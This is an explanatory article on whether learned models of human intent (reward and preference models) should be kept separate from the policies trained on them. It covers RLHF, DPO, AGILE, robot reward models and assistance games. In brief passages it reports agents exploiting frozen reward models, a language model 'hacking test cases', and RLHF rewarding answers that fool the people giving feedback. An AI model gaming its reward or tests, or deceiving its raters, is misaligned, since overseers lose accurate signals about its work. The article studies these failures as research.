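# Separating learned models of human intent from the policies that act on them

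## How an intent model and a policy work together

An AI system that acts for people needs some grasp of what they want and a way to get it done. Designers can train one network to do both, or train one model to judge behaviour and another to act. *Intent model* is an umbrella term for any learned model that rates behaviour against what people want or forbid and is separate from the part that acts. The part that acts is a *policy*, which chooses actions (or words, in a chatbot) based on what it has observed. Splitting the two is attractive because an intent model that really is separate might be reused with other policies. Reinforcement learning theory and experiments with language models and robots can help show whether this works in practice.

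For example, someone tells a one-armed robot and a two-armed robot to "put the mug in the sink," and the same intent model scores video of both.

### Policies, bodies and rewards

The standard vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, and Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* defines most of it. The *state* is the situation at one moment, including where the mug and gripper are and whether a plate blocks the sink. An *action* is what the robot does next, here a command to its motors. A *policy* is a function that gives the probability of each available action in each state. The *dynamics* are the rule for which state follows when the robot takes an action in a given state, and they can involve chance, as when a wet handle slips one time in ten. A *trajectory* is the record of one attempt, either as states and actions or as video. Its probability is the probability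 of the starting state, times the policy's probability for each action taken, times the dynamics' probability for each transition.

The two robots differ in *embodiment*, meaning the body's shape, joints, sensors and available actions. The two-armed robot can hold the mug in one hand while it lifts a plate out of the sink with the other, but the one-armed robot has to put the mug down first. Their trajectories will be quite different even when both end with the mug in the right place, so a model that scores both has to identify what the two attempts have in common.

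A *reward* is a number given for taking an action in a state. The *return* is the sum of rewards over an attempt, often with later rewards counting for less. *Reinforcement learning* trains a policy by trial and error. The policy acts and collects rewards, and the training algorithm shifts it towards behaviour that brought a higher return. In the textbook setting, the reward is a fixed part of the environment, so somebody has to write the rule for it. For mugs this is harder than it looks, because a rule that rewards closeness to the sink also rewards throwing a mug into it.

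A *reward model* is an intent model that learns a score from people, and a policy can then train to raise that score. A *constraint model* is narrower and only marks behaviour that is forbidden whatever the task, such as swinging a mug past someone's face.

### Learning a score from comparisons

People often find it easier to choose between two attempts than to demonstrate a good one. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), whose method later work followed, a person watched two short clips and picked the better one, called them equal, or declined to compare them. Pairs the person declined to compare were excluded from the data. A reward model trained on such judgements is called a *preference model*.

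Turning choices into scores takes an assumption about how the two relate. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each attempt a hidden score r and makes the probability of a choice depend on the gap between two scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Suppose the model scores an attempt 2.3 when the robot sets the mug down gently and 1.3 when it drops the mug from a height. The gap is 1, so the formula predicts that people will prefer the gentle attempt 73% of the time. A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 2 gives 88%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Elo ratings in chess work similarly, using the difference between two players' ratings to predict the odds that one beats the other.

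Training adjusts the model to make the choices people made as probable as possible. For each pair, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the human's choice. If the preferred clip scores 1 higher than the other, the loss is 0.31. If it scores 1 lower, the loss is 1.31 and the correction is larger. For language models, as Lambert describes, engineers usually add a small output layer to an existing model so that it returns a single number for a prompt and its answer.

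This procedure's predictions depend only on differences between scores, which matters for reuse. Adding 10 to every score, for example, changes no prediction. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) makes the more general point that comparisons between answers to the same prompt don't determine the zero point for that prompt's scores. The same is true of robots. If people compare one-armed clips only with one-armed clips, and two-armed clips only with two-armed clips, the data don't determine how a score of 2 for one robot relates to a score of 2 for the other.

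Bradley-Terry also treats disagreement as noise around a single true score, which is a strong assumption. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) cites agreement rates between annotators of 68% and 72% in two prominent language-model studies. Some of the disagreement is surely carelessness, but some must come from people wanting different things, and the formula cannot distinguish the two.

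### From scores to behaviour

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, fits a reward model to human judgements and then trains a policy to raise its score. The training seldom starts from nothing. It starts from a policy that is already competent, the *reference policy*, and charges a price for straying from it:

maximize: expected reward − β × KL(new policy ‖ reference policy)

KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another, and β sets the price. The problem has an exact solution:

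new policy(y given x) = reference policy(y given x) × exp(reward(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Here x is the situation, y is a possible response, and Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The formula multiplies the probability of each response under the reference policy by a factor that grows exponentially with the response's score, then rescales the results. Some invented numbers for the mug show the effect, with β = 1 and the choice of grip as the only decision.

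| Way of moving the mug | Score | One-armed, before | One-armed, after | Two-armed, before | Two-armed, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One hand, by the handle | 1 | 70% | 86% | 50% | 36% |
| One hand, by the rim | 0 | 30% | 14% | 20% | 5% |
| Both hands | 2 | 0% | 0% | 30% | 59% |

The two robots end up with different policies even though the scores are the same for both. The one-armed robot never chooses the best-scoring option, because training multiplies its initial probability of doing so, which is zero. The policy also depends on the size of the penalty, β. The two-armed robot uses both hands 81% of the time when β is 0.5, but only 36% when β is 5, which is barely more than before training.

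Korbak and colleagues read the formula as Bayesian updating, with the reference policy as the prior belief and the score as the evidence. They also show that without the penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the single top-scoring response, even when the reward captures human preferences perfectly. Rafailov and colleagues give a more practical reason for the penalty, which is that the reward model is only accurate near the kind of behaviour it learned from.

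A constraint can be applied in the same way, by replacing the exponential factor with 0 for forbidden behaviour and 1 for everything else. Forbidden behaviour then has zero probability, and the remaining options keep their relative probabilities.

*Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces the formula to the Boltzmann (or Gibbs) distribution of statistical physics and to work in control theory from 2005 and 2007.

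Z(x) is a sum over every possible response, which has far too many terms to compute, so engineers approximate the solution with reinforcement learning. A bad result can therefore come from wrong scores or from training that never got close to the policy the scores imply. The formula also suits language models better than robots, because standard RLHF treats a whole answer as one action that does not determine the next prompt. A robot takes many actions in a row, and its state after each one depends on both the action and the environment's dynamics.

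### Four places to connect the two

The best-known way to connect an intent model and a policy is to train the policy on the model's rewards. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) describes this as a loop. A user gives feedback on trajectories, the reward model learns from that feedback, and the policy trains on the model's rewards, producing new trajectories for the user to assess. *Robometer* (2026) describes a reward model similar to the mug judge in the example. It is meant to score many robots, including those with bodies absent from its training data, and to supply rewards from which policies can learn.

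An intent model can also rank finished attempts. For example, the robot tries a task five times, the model ranks the attempts, and the designer keeps only the best as training examples. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a survey of about 150 methods for checking robot behaviour, describes this kind of filtering and a closely related method in which the model ranks candidate actions before the robot moves.

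As a run-time check, the model scores an attempt in progress and triggers a stop or a call for help. *Reward-DAgger* (2026) uses a frozen copy of the reward model Robometer to determine when a human operator should take over. It used the same model and settings, without further tuning, on eight simulated and real tasks and with policies of different architectures. It rarely called for help during attempts that were going well, whereas two earlier methods often did. This is evidence that the reward model can be reused, but the test was undemanding because no policy was training to raise the score. The real-robot trials were also small, with 20 attempts for each version of the policy.

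The last way an intent model can work with a policy is by giving it instructions. In *Hi Robot* (2025), a high-level vision-language model (VLM), which takes both images and text as input, turns an open-ended request into short commands, and a low-level policy turns the commands into movement. *What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies* (2026) prompts a VLM to give a two-armed robot one command at a time, each doable within ten seconds and suited to the policy's demonstrated abilities. Unlike a model that judges the final scene, a model that gives instructions has to account for the robot's body, since "Lift the plate with your left hand" is no use to a robot with one arm.

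Google's Gemini Robotics ER 2 fills more than one of these roles. According to *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026), it plans the steps, passes the movements to "any given lower level" policy, and checks from video whether each step is complete. When sorting video frames into five bands of progress, it chose the correct band 57.4% of the time, against 20% for random guessing. Models that give instructions fit the definition of an intent model least well, because they decide what to do next as well as judge what has happened. *Hi Robot* describes both levels of its system as parts of a single policy.

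These uses differ in how accurate the model has to be. A model used for ranking only has to get the order right, but one used for training has to be much more accurate, because the policy searches for whatever scores highest, including cases where the score is wrong. Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026) state the rule in *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* that the harder a use optimizes against the reward, the more faithful the reward has to be.

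### What a score stands for

A score of 0.8 can mean different things when it comes from different models. The survey by Liang and colleagues sorts 114 robotic reward models into five families by what their outputs represent.

| Family | Question | An answer for the mug |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Is the task done, or will it fail? | Done |
| Absolute progress | How far along is it? | 60% complete |
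| Relative | Which is better? | The gentle placement beats the drop |
| Temporal value | Which stage is it at, how long is left, or what return is expected? | Eight seconds to go |
| Hybrid | Several of these together | 60% complete, not yet done, better than the last attempt |

A Bradley-Terry preference model belongs to the relative family. Robometer is a hybrid that returns progress, success and a preference from one network.

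The families give different results when something goes wrong. If the robot is holding the mug over the sink and drops it back on the counter, unbroken, an outcome score still gives "not done", while a progress score should fall. The expected return may hardly change if the policy is good at picking things up again, because expected return depends on the policy that continues the task. With a clumsier policy, the old estimate would be wrong even though the scene is identical. Time to completion similarly depends on speed, since a slow robot takes longer to finish from the same position.

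Progress scores can also depend on the robot's body, in a subtler way. When the one-armed robot sets the mug down to clear a plate, a score that measures resemblance to the finished scene can fall, while a score that follows a list of steps can rise if the list includes that step. Whether a model can be reused on a different robot therefore depends partly on what the model predicts. A prediction of whether the mug is in the sink transfers better than a prediction of the return a particular robot should expect. This could be tested on real robots, since the survey's benchmark, RRM-Bench-1K, includes both single-arm and dual-arm robots.

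### Three positions

Leike and colleagues argue for full separation, in which developers learn what people want separately from how to achieve it and plug in more capable agents as they become available. The opposing approach is to keep intent inside the policy because, as Rafailov and colleagues showed, training directly on human comparisons makes the policy its own implicit reward model. This also removes a resource-intensive extra stage. A middle option would be to separate only the limits, so that many policies share one constraint model and each learns its goals in its own way.

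Theory and experiment can address much of the disagreement. One open question is whether a learned reward still works when a different agent trains on it, or when a robot with a different body does the same task. It is also unclear whether pooling data from many robots makes a reward model better or worse, and how many language models a single reward model can train. Policies may also learn to exploit the errors of a separate intent model, or may ignore the model.

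## The case for a separate, reusable intent model

The claim that goals transfer to new settings more easily than behaviours is older than deep learning. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Ng and Russell inferred a reward function that would explain an expert's behaviour. They called the reward function "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task." As The Gradient's *Learning from humans* (2018) explains, a designer who has the right reward can use ordinary reinforcement learning to search for a policy.

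*From Language to Goals* (Fu, Korattikara et al., 2019) gives the example of a household agent told to "go to the fruit bowl." The reward can be little more than a fruit-bowl detector running on the agent's camera, and the same detector works in every house, whereas a policy needs a different route for each one. Even within one house, a newly polished floor can make the old way of turning a corner fail without changing the goal.

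The argument depends on having the right reward, and behaviour alone does not reveal it. Take an expert who always chooses action a₁ (relabelling the actions in each state covers every other case). Ng and Russell proved that this behaviour is optimal exactly when, for every other action a,

(P_a₁ − P_a)(I − γP_a₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0

R lists the reward in each state, P_a holds the probabilities of moving from state to state under action a, I is the identity matrix, and γ, which is less than 1, discounts later rewards. The product (I − γP_a₁)⁻¹R is the expected return from each state if the expert keeps taking a₁. The condition therefore means that a₁ leads, on average, to states at least as good as those reached by any other action. Many rewards satisfy it, and a reward of zero everywhere satisfies it for any behaviour. Ng and Russell's algorithms pick a reward under which the expert's actions beat the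 alternatives by a wide margin, and they favour small rewards in few states. This is sensible, but it cannot guarantee that the chosen reward is the expert's own. Later proofs establish when a learned reward transfers.

### Learning the "What?" apart from the "How?"

Leike and colleagues apply the idea to rewards that a model learns from people's feedback, calling the goal the "What?" and the means of reaching it the "How?". They argue that a suitable reward exists whenever acceptable behaviour is possible, because one could reward the agent only while its whole history so far is acceptable. Whether a model can learn such a reward from a practical amount of feedback is much less certain. Their case has five premises, two they call assumptions and three they list as advantages.

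| Premise | What would have to be true | Has later work tested it? |
|---|---|---|
| A model can learn people's intentions accurately enough | Its errors are too small or too rare for a policy to profit from them | Yes, with robots and language models |
| Judging an outcome is easier than producing it | People can recognize success, including success that only looks real | Partly, and the answer varies by task |
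| Feedback on a model costs less than feedback on every action | The model generalizes from the attempts people rated to the ones they didn't | Partly, through counts of labels |
| Engineers can tell a fault in the objective from a fault in the policy | They can check the reward model without relying on the policy | Partly, where a true score is available |
| A more capable agent can train on the same reward model | The model stays accurate on behaviour the old agent never produced | Yes, by training new policies on old reward models |

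Leike and colleagues argue that models can learn human intent accurately because most people learn what others want, and because machine learning has learned other fuzzy concepts, such as the visual difference between a cat and a dog, when given enough labels. Researchers can check this in Atari games by comparing the learned reward with the game's own score. In the nine games that Leike and colleagues show, the learned reward tracked the score well in Beamrider, Hero and Q\*bert, and badly in Private Eye, Breakout and Montezuma's Revenge. So the accuracy of a single method can vary a great deal between tasks that look similar to an outsider.

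The idea that judging is easier than doing has support from computer science. Finding a round trip that visits every point in a network once can take exponential time with known methods, but checking a proposed trip is quick. Jan Leike returned to the point in a later essay, *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), with an example from academic publishing. A paper for NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, takes perhaps 1,000 hours to write and about 12 hours to review, yet separate committees agree 77% of the time on whether to accept it. That figure is less impressive than it sounds, because two committees that each accepted a quarter of papers at random would agree 62.5% of the time.

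The essay also lists exceptions. Writing one's own signature is easier than telling whether a signature is genuine, and a reviewer who cannot safely run a piece of code may find it easier to rewrite the code than to find a flaw hidden in it. Leike's *Alignment is not solved* (2026) describes a related failure in Claude Sonnet 3.7, an Anthropic language model that was prone to "hacking test cases." Tests are an easy way to judge a program's outcome, but a program can pass them without doing what its user wanted. The premise seems safest for tasks like the mug in the sink, where success is visible and the robot has little opportunity to fake it.

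The amount of human labelling was a pressing concern when Leike and colleagues wrote, since an agent could need weeks of play to learn one Atari game and nobody could rate every move. A reward model can supply the missing ratings. People also don't have to work out which of several hundred moves led to a win, because they judge the result and the training algorithm assigns the credit. For language models the saving has sometimes been smaller. Leike wrote in a 2022 essay that training InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained with RLHF, took about 50,000 human comparisons and 300,000 episodes, and that people could have labelled every episode by hand. Reusing a reward model would save more labelling by applying the same labels to several policies, provided that each new policy does not need many new ones.

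For an engineer, perhaps the most useful reason to separate the intent model from the policy is that it helps show which one is at fault. If the robot throws the mug and the model gives the throw a high score, the objective is wrong. If the model gives the throw a low score and the robot keeps throwing, policy training has failed, perhaps because the robot has never found a gentler way. Leike and colleagues call this second failure a "reward-result gap." Engineers can also test a reward model on human judgements held back from its training, which allows them to trust the objective and the policy to different degrees. Leike and colleagues also argue that if judging is easier than doing, the reward model should be easier to interpret and debug than the policy. This doesn't quite follow, because a neural network can judge a simple task in a way that nobody can interpret.

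Reuse depends most on the last premise, that a better agent can simply replace the old one. Leike and colleagues acknowledged its weakness. They wrote that a change in the kind of situation the system meets is a worse problem for the reward model than for the policy, because an intact reward model can sometimes be used to repair a policy. They also reported that new agents had learned to exploit frozen reward models, even in Hero, where the learned reward had tracked the score well. Their main remedy was to keep collecting feedback while the agent trains. This may work, but it gives up part of the original attraction, because a reward model that needs new feedback for every new agent can't be reused as it is, even though it is separate from the policy.

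### AGILE: learning goals from pictures of finished work

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning Informed by Natural Language* (Luketina, Nardelli et al., 2019) describes a common design for agents that follow instructions. One module learns to interpret instructions and turn them into rewards, and a separate policy or planner uses those rewards. An early example is AGILE (Adversarial Goal-Induced Learning from Examples), from *Learning to Understand Goal Specifications by Modelling Reward* (Bahdanau, Hill et al., 2018).

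AGILE's world is a grid of five by five cells containing circles, triangles and squares in three colours. The agent moves around, picks blocks up and puts them down. Experts supply pictures of finished states, each with the instruction it satisfies, and do not show how to get there. Training then runs as follows:

1. The policy receives an instruction, for example to put a red circle north of a blue square, and acts. The system stores the states it visits along with the instruction.
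2. The reward model looks at an instruction and a picture and estimates the probability D that the picture shows the goal. It learns to give expert pictures a high D and the policy's stored states a low one, by reducing the loss −log D(expert state) − log(1 − D(policy state)).
3. The policy earns a reward of 1 at each step where D is above 0.5, and 0 otherwise. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm trains it to collect more.
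4. The two networks keep training side by side, with no shared parameters.

Once the policy in this loop becomes good, many of its states really are goals, and the second step trains the reward model to reject them. Bahdanau and colleagues dealt with this problem by ranking the policy's states by D, discarding the top 75%, and using the rest as examples of failure. When they discarded fewer, the policy learned faster at first but started to get worse after 100 to 200 million steps.

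With the correction in place, the policy succeeded in 99.5% of episodes across 990 possible instructions. A policy trained on the true, hand-programmed reward, with reward prediction as an extra training task, reached 99.9%. Without the extra task, it learned more slowly than AGILE's policy, possibly because AGILE's reward model gave rewards more readily early on, which gave the policy something to learn from. The reward model also had to learn from the pictures that "north of" meant immediately north of. When Bahdanau and colleagues held back a tenth of the instructions from training, the policy did as well on those as on the rest.

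These results also show how much feedback was needed. About 8,000 examples were enough for 60% success, but the best performance took around 130,000. That is a lot of pictures for a world of 25 cells, but only about one for every 3,800 of the 500 million training steps.

A second task was closer to AGILE's intended use, where nobody has written a reward function. The agent had to arrange blocks into shapes such as a line or a circle, anywhere on the grid and in any orientation. Bahdanau and colleagues trained on 100,000 examples out of some 390 million correct states and judged 200 final states by eye. The agent built the right shape 58% of the time, with 92% success when the grid held four blocks and 24% when it held eight. With eight blocks, it tended to move towards the right shape and then get stuck behind blocks of the other colour. This looks more like a fault in the policy than in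 the objective, and a separate reward model makes it possible to investigate which is at fault.

### When the environment changed

Bahdanau and colleagues ran the most relevant test for reuse after training. They made every red square immovable, which left nearly all the instructions possible but ruled out some of the old ways of carrying them out. On instructions that mentioned a red square, the policy's success rate fell from 98% to 52%. They then froze the reward model and trained the policy further in the altered world, using only the reward model's scores, with no new expert examples. The success rate rose to 69.3%.

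So the old reward model recovered a little over a third of the loss. This supports the idea that knowledge of the goal stays useful longer than knowledge of the method. But most of the loss remained, possibly because the reward model had errors, the policy had too little training, or its earlier behavior was hard to change.

The policy that trained in the altered world was also the one the reward model had originally trained with, so the model had learned what failure looks like from the states that policy visited. The experiment shows that the two networks can hold separate roles. It is much weaker evidence that an unrelated agent could train on the same reward model, since that agent might reach states the model had never learned to reject. Fu and colleagues made a similar criticism, that AGILE's training method does not guarantee that its reward will produce expert-like behaviour when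 an agent optimizes it in a new environment. An agent with a different body would add a further difficulty. Bahdanau and colleagues pointed out that in a realistic three-dimensional setting, the system would have to learn to ignore the agent's own body parts and the difference between the expert's viewpoint and the agent's.

Fu and colleagues' own experiment comes closer to reuse. They trained a reward on expert demonstrations in simulated houses with known layouts, so they could compute the best policy for any candidate reward exactly. Each update raised the reward for what the experts did more often than that policy, and lowered it for what they did less often. An agent could then use the finished reward to learn by trial and error in a house it had no map of. The data covered 1,413 tasks in 76 house layouts, including 173 tasks in houses absent from training. The learned rewards transferred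 to new tasks and new houses, while policies trained directly to follow the commands did poorly.

The comparison favours the reward in one respect, because the reward-based agent trained in the new house and the directly trained policy had to act there without further training. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that a policy may be the better choice where retraining would take too long or be unsafe. Their agents also had the same four actions and the same kind of camera image, with every object already labelled, so the experiment tested transfer to a new house but not to a different body.

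### Why roboticists want one

In robotics the motive is often practical. Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) observe in *RoboReward* that reinforcement learning on real robots has relied on either human labels or brittle reward rules that engineers tune by trial and error. This is tolerable for a robot that does one job, but a general policy that accepts any instruction would need a separate rule for every task. *Video-Language Critic* (2024) therefore sets out to learn a single "embodiment-agnostic, language-conditioned reward function," which takes the task in words and does not depend on the robot's body. *Large Reward Models* (2026) adapts a VLM to score robot video and uses the scores to improve policies in simulation and on two real robot platforms.

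Lee and colleagues also tested how much a reward model's accuracy matters. On three simulated tasks, they trained policies with reward models of varying quality and found a correlation of 0.83 between a reward model's accuracy on held-out attempts and the resulting policy's success. They then had 22 VLMs score 2,831 recorded attempts by 14 types of robot, and none did well across all the tasks. Two models they trained on 45,000 scored attempts ranked first and fourth. In reinforcement learning on a real robot, the larger of the two produced better policies than Google's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 did, but human ratings produced better ones still.

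The robotics case doesn't depend on all of Leike and colleagues' argument. A reward model that covers hundreds of tasks for one robot saves engineers from writing hundreds of rules, even if no other robot trains on it.

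## The case for keeping intent inside the policy

Someone with only one policy to train may not need a separate reward model. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), introduced by Rafailov and colleagues, trains a language model directly on human comparisons, with no reward model and no reinforcement learning. Two other arguments against separation apply even where DPO does not. An agent that learns what people want while it works can ask questions at the right moment, and a judge that reads the policy's internal activations may detect signs of trouble that don't show in its behaviour.

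### The reward inside a language model

DPO starts from the exact solution to the RLHF problem. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward for a response y to a prompt x in terms of the policy:

reward(x, y) = β log[policy(y given x) / reference policy(y given x)] + β log Z(x)

Z(x) is impractical to compute, but it depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when the Bradley-Terry formula takes the difference between two scores for the same prompt. If people preferred response A to response B, the training loss becomes

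−log σ(β log[policy(A) / reference(A)] − β log[policy(B) / reference(B)])

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)). This is the usual loss for a preference model, with β log(policy / reference) in place of the score. That quantity is the *implicit reward*. Each training step makes A more likely relative to B.

The two-armed robot in the mug example started with probabilities of 50% for the handle, 20% for the rim and 30% for both hands, and training changed them to 36%, 5% and 59%. With β = 1, its implicit rewards are −0.33, −1.33 and 0.67. These are the original scores of 1, 0 and 2 minus log Z, which is 1.33.

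The example also shows why an implicit reward belongs to one model. The one-armed robot learned from the same scores, but its implicit rewards are 0.21 for the handle and −0.79 for the rim, and it has none for using both hands, because the formula would divide zero by zero. The trained policy alone is also not enough to recover the reward. The two-armed robot started out favouring the handle, so a reward calculated only from its final probabilities would put using both hands ahead of the handle by 0.49 rather than 1. Anyone who wants to reuse the reward has to keep both the trained policy and its reference, and both have to assign a probability to the behaviour in question. This is fairly easy for text, since a language model can compute the probability of an answer that another model wrote. It is much harder for robots whose policies output commands to different sets of joints.

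Storing the reward this way loses nothing in principle. Rafailov and colleagues proved that, under mild assumptions, an implicit reward can represent any pattern of preferences that fits the Bradley-Terry model. In tests on language models with up to 6 billion parameters, DPO controlled the sentiment of text better than standard RLHF, and matched or beat it at summarization and single-turn dialogue. DPO was also much simpler to run, because RLHF trains several models and generates new text throughout training.

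### When two stages beat one

Whether skipping the reward model leads to a worse policy depends on what the reward and policy networks can each represent. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2026) compares the best policies that DPO and two-stage RLHF can reach with unlimited data and perfect training. It calls a reward model misspecified if no setting of its parameters produces the true reward, and a policy misspecified if no setting produces the optimal policy.

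| | Reward model can represent the true reward | Reward model is misspecified |
|---|---|---|
| Policy can represent the optimal policy | Tie | DPO does at least as well, and sometimes better |
| Policy is misspecified | RLHF does at least as well, and sometimes better | Either can win |

DPO has the advantage when only the reward model is misspecified, because RLHF trains the policy only on what the reward model captures. This is a realistic concern, since OpenAI's InstructGPT used a reward model with 6 billion parameters to train a policy with 175 billion. When only the policy is misspecified, RLHF can learn the right reward and then find the best policy the network can represent. DPO may settle on a worse one, and online DPO, which collects new comparisons from the policy during training, does not always help. If both models are misspecified but can represent exactly the same rewards,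 ordinary DPO ties with RLHF and online DPO can beat both.

Shi and colleagues argue that a policy is more likely to be misspecified than a reward model of the same size, because it has a harder function to fit. A reward model only has to score finished answers. A language model produces an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so the optimal policy has to reflect, at every token, how well the answer is likely to turn out. They write this quantity as q\*. At the last token it equals the reward, and at each earlier token it is

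q\*(token) = β log E[exp(q\*(next token) / β)]

where E averages over the next tokens that the reference policy might produce. A simple reward can therefore give the policy a complicated target. If the reward only checked whether a letter ended politely, for example, a reward model could look at the last line, but the policy would need to reflect from the first word how likely the reference policy was to end politely from there.

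The harder target can also require more data. Shi and colleagues constructed a task with two-token answers in which only k of d features affect the reward. With n comparisons, a separate reward model's error can shrink in proportion to k log d / n, while DPO's error is at least proportional to d / n. If 10 of 1,000 features matter, that is a factor of about 14, ignoring constants. However, the better rate applies to an estimator that limits how many features it uses, which generally takes a lot of computation. The error of the faster estimator is only guaranteed to shrink in proportion to √(k log d / n), which is no better than d / n at the large sample sizes for which they proved DPO's limit.

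The experiments used GPT-2 Large, a 774-million-parameter language model, and treated another model's scores as the true reward. When most of the reward model's layers were frozen, online DPO did better than RLHF. When RLHF was given the true reward and half of the policy's layers were frozen, RLHF did better. In a separate test with 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons, a reward model learned the preferences better than DPO did as the data became scarcer. These results fit the theory, but a designer can't use them to choose a method, because nobody knows the true human reward or whether a given network can represent it.

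Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, dispute even the tie. The exact solution implies that

log[policy(A) / policy(B)] = log[reference(A) / reference(B)] + (reward(A) − reward(B)) / β

If people prefer A to B by a score gap of 1, β is 1, and the reference policy produces B ten times as often as A, the optimal policy still produces B 3.7 times as often as A. RLHF and DPO share this optimum, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge, so their conclusion that the two methods are equivalent only if the reference policy is good enough seems too strong. Shi and colleagues' proof that the methods tie needs no such condition. Yang and colleagues' more practical concern is that DPO's corrections shrink as the policy improves on its reference, so training can stall while the policy still favours the worse answer.

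Keeping intent inside the policy means that a single network supplies both the reward and the behaviour, but the two can still disagree. In the example, the implicit reward ranks A above B, as people do, because training made A more likely than it was before, yet the policy mostly produces B.

### Implicit rewards as judges

If a model trained with DPO judged other models' answers as well as a separate reward model does, designers could skip training the reward model and still have a reward to reuse. Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) tested this in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, using three language models of 2 to 7 billion parameters. They trained both kinds of reward on one dataset of human or AI preferences and measured how often each picked the preferred answer, both on new examples from that dataset and on five other datasets.

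On the same dataset, the implicit reward and the separate reward model performed about equally, with the separate model ahead in 52% of the experiments. On the other datasets, the separate model was ahead in more than 90%, although the gaps were small. Across all the tests on unfamiliar data, the implicit reward was 3% less accurate on average and 7% less accurate at worst. It was also worse when the prompts were familiar but a different language model had written the answers, which is what would happen with reuse.

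Lin and colleagues labeled new answers for further rounds of DPO using either a separate reward model or the policy's own implicit reward. The starting policy, already trained once with DPO, won 10.1% of comparisons against GPT-4. After two more rounds, it won 13.9% with labels from the separate reward model and 11.1% with labels from the implicit reward. So a separate reward model can be useful even when the policy is trained with DPO.

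Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, looked for the cause. A separate reward model and an implicit one can share the same language model, data and loss, and differ only in how they compute the score. The separate model applies one layer of weights to the network's internal representation of the whole answer. When training raises the score of one answer, it also tends to raise the scores of answers with similar representations, which often have similar meanings. An implicit reward is instead computed from the probabilities of individual tokens. Making one word more likely can make its synonym less likely, because the probabilities of all possible words at a position must add up to 1.

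Razin and colleagues tested this with prompts that asked whether a model agreed with a statement. The preferred answers expressed agreement in four fixed wordings, and the rejected ones expressed disagreement in four others. The separate reward model and the implicit reward both learned to rank these answers perfectly. When the answers were paraphrased, the separate reward model still ranked all of them correctly, but the implicit reward was right only about 2% of the time. Guessing would have scored 50%, so training had pushed the implicit reward toward the wrong answers on the paraphrases.

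Their results on realistic data are more mixed. The table gives average accuracy across six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters.

| Trained on | Tested on | Separate reward model | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | New chat examples | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| Chat | Chat answers, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| Chat | Maths and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Maths | New maths examples | 97.1% | 97.2% |
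| Maths | Maths from another dataset | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Maths | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The implicit reward did better when the subject changed from chat to maths and code, and Razin and colleagues leave the reason for future work. Implicit rewards therefore do not always generalize worse. They do seem worse at recognizing familiar content in unfamiliar words, which matters a great deal for reuse because a new policy will often express the same things differently.

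Razin and colleagues show that a model can learn to recognize good answers through implicit rewards without learning to produce them, contrary to some researchers' suggestion that implicit rewards struggle because the model has to learn both. An implicit reward measures how much more likely an answer has become, so a correct answer can get a high score while remaining extremely rare. If the reference policy solves a problem once in a billion attempts, raising that to 2.7 in a billion gives an implicit reward of 1 when β = 1. In their experiment on finding round trips through a network, a model chose the correct trip over an incorrect one 99.3% of the time, slightly more often than a separate reward model, but could not produce a single correct trip.

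### Asking while acting

An agent that stops learning what people want before it starts a task can't decide partway through that it needs to ask something. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) proposed a different setup, now usually called an *assistance game*. A human and a robot act in the same environment and both receive the human's reward, but the robot doesn't know at first what that reward is, so its best strategy must account for what it could still learn.

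*Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (Shah et al., 2020) uses this setup to argue against separation. In one example, a robot has to bake a pie without knowing whether the person wants apple, blueberry or cherry, and the person is too busy to answer. Every pie needs dough, so the robot makes the dough and waits to learn about the filling. An agent that must settle on a reward before it acts would have to guess the filling, because it can't plan to use information that arrives later.

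Another example concerns which questions are worth asking. The robot knows that the person wants apple pie, but some of the apples may have worms, and it doesn't know whether those go in the compost or the trash. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one batch in five has worms, each bin is equally likely to be the right one, a question causes the person 1 unit of annoyance, and using the wrong bin causes 6. Asking in advance always causes 1 unit. Never asking causes 0.6 on average, because the robot uses the wrong bin in one batch out of ten. Asking only after finding worms causes 0.2 on average, but an agent that has to ask all its questions before it starts can't do this. The difference would be larger in a real household, where people have hundreds of preferences and most of them don't come up on a given day.

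*AssistanceZero* (2025) also argues that assistance games give an assistant less reason to deceive people than RLHF does. RLHF rewards an assistant for getting good feedback, so it can reward an answer that fools the person giving the feedback. In an assistance game, the assistant's performance depends on the person's actual reward, which fooling them does not improve. However, this advantage depends on how accurate the assistant's assumptions about people are. For example, if it wrongly assumes that people always correct bad work, it will treat silence as approval.

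The usual objection to assistance games is that they are too hard to solve at scale. The assistant has to plan for every goal the person might have, and just twenty yes-or-no preferences make more than a million combinations. It also has to consider how each of its actions would change what it learns, and it needs a model of how people's behavior depends on what they want. An ideal assistant would keep track of its uncertainty about the person's goals, but a neural network trained on the game could learn to score well some other way, and might then stop being cautious in situations unlike its training.

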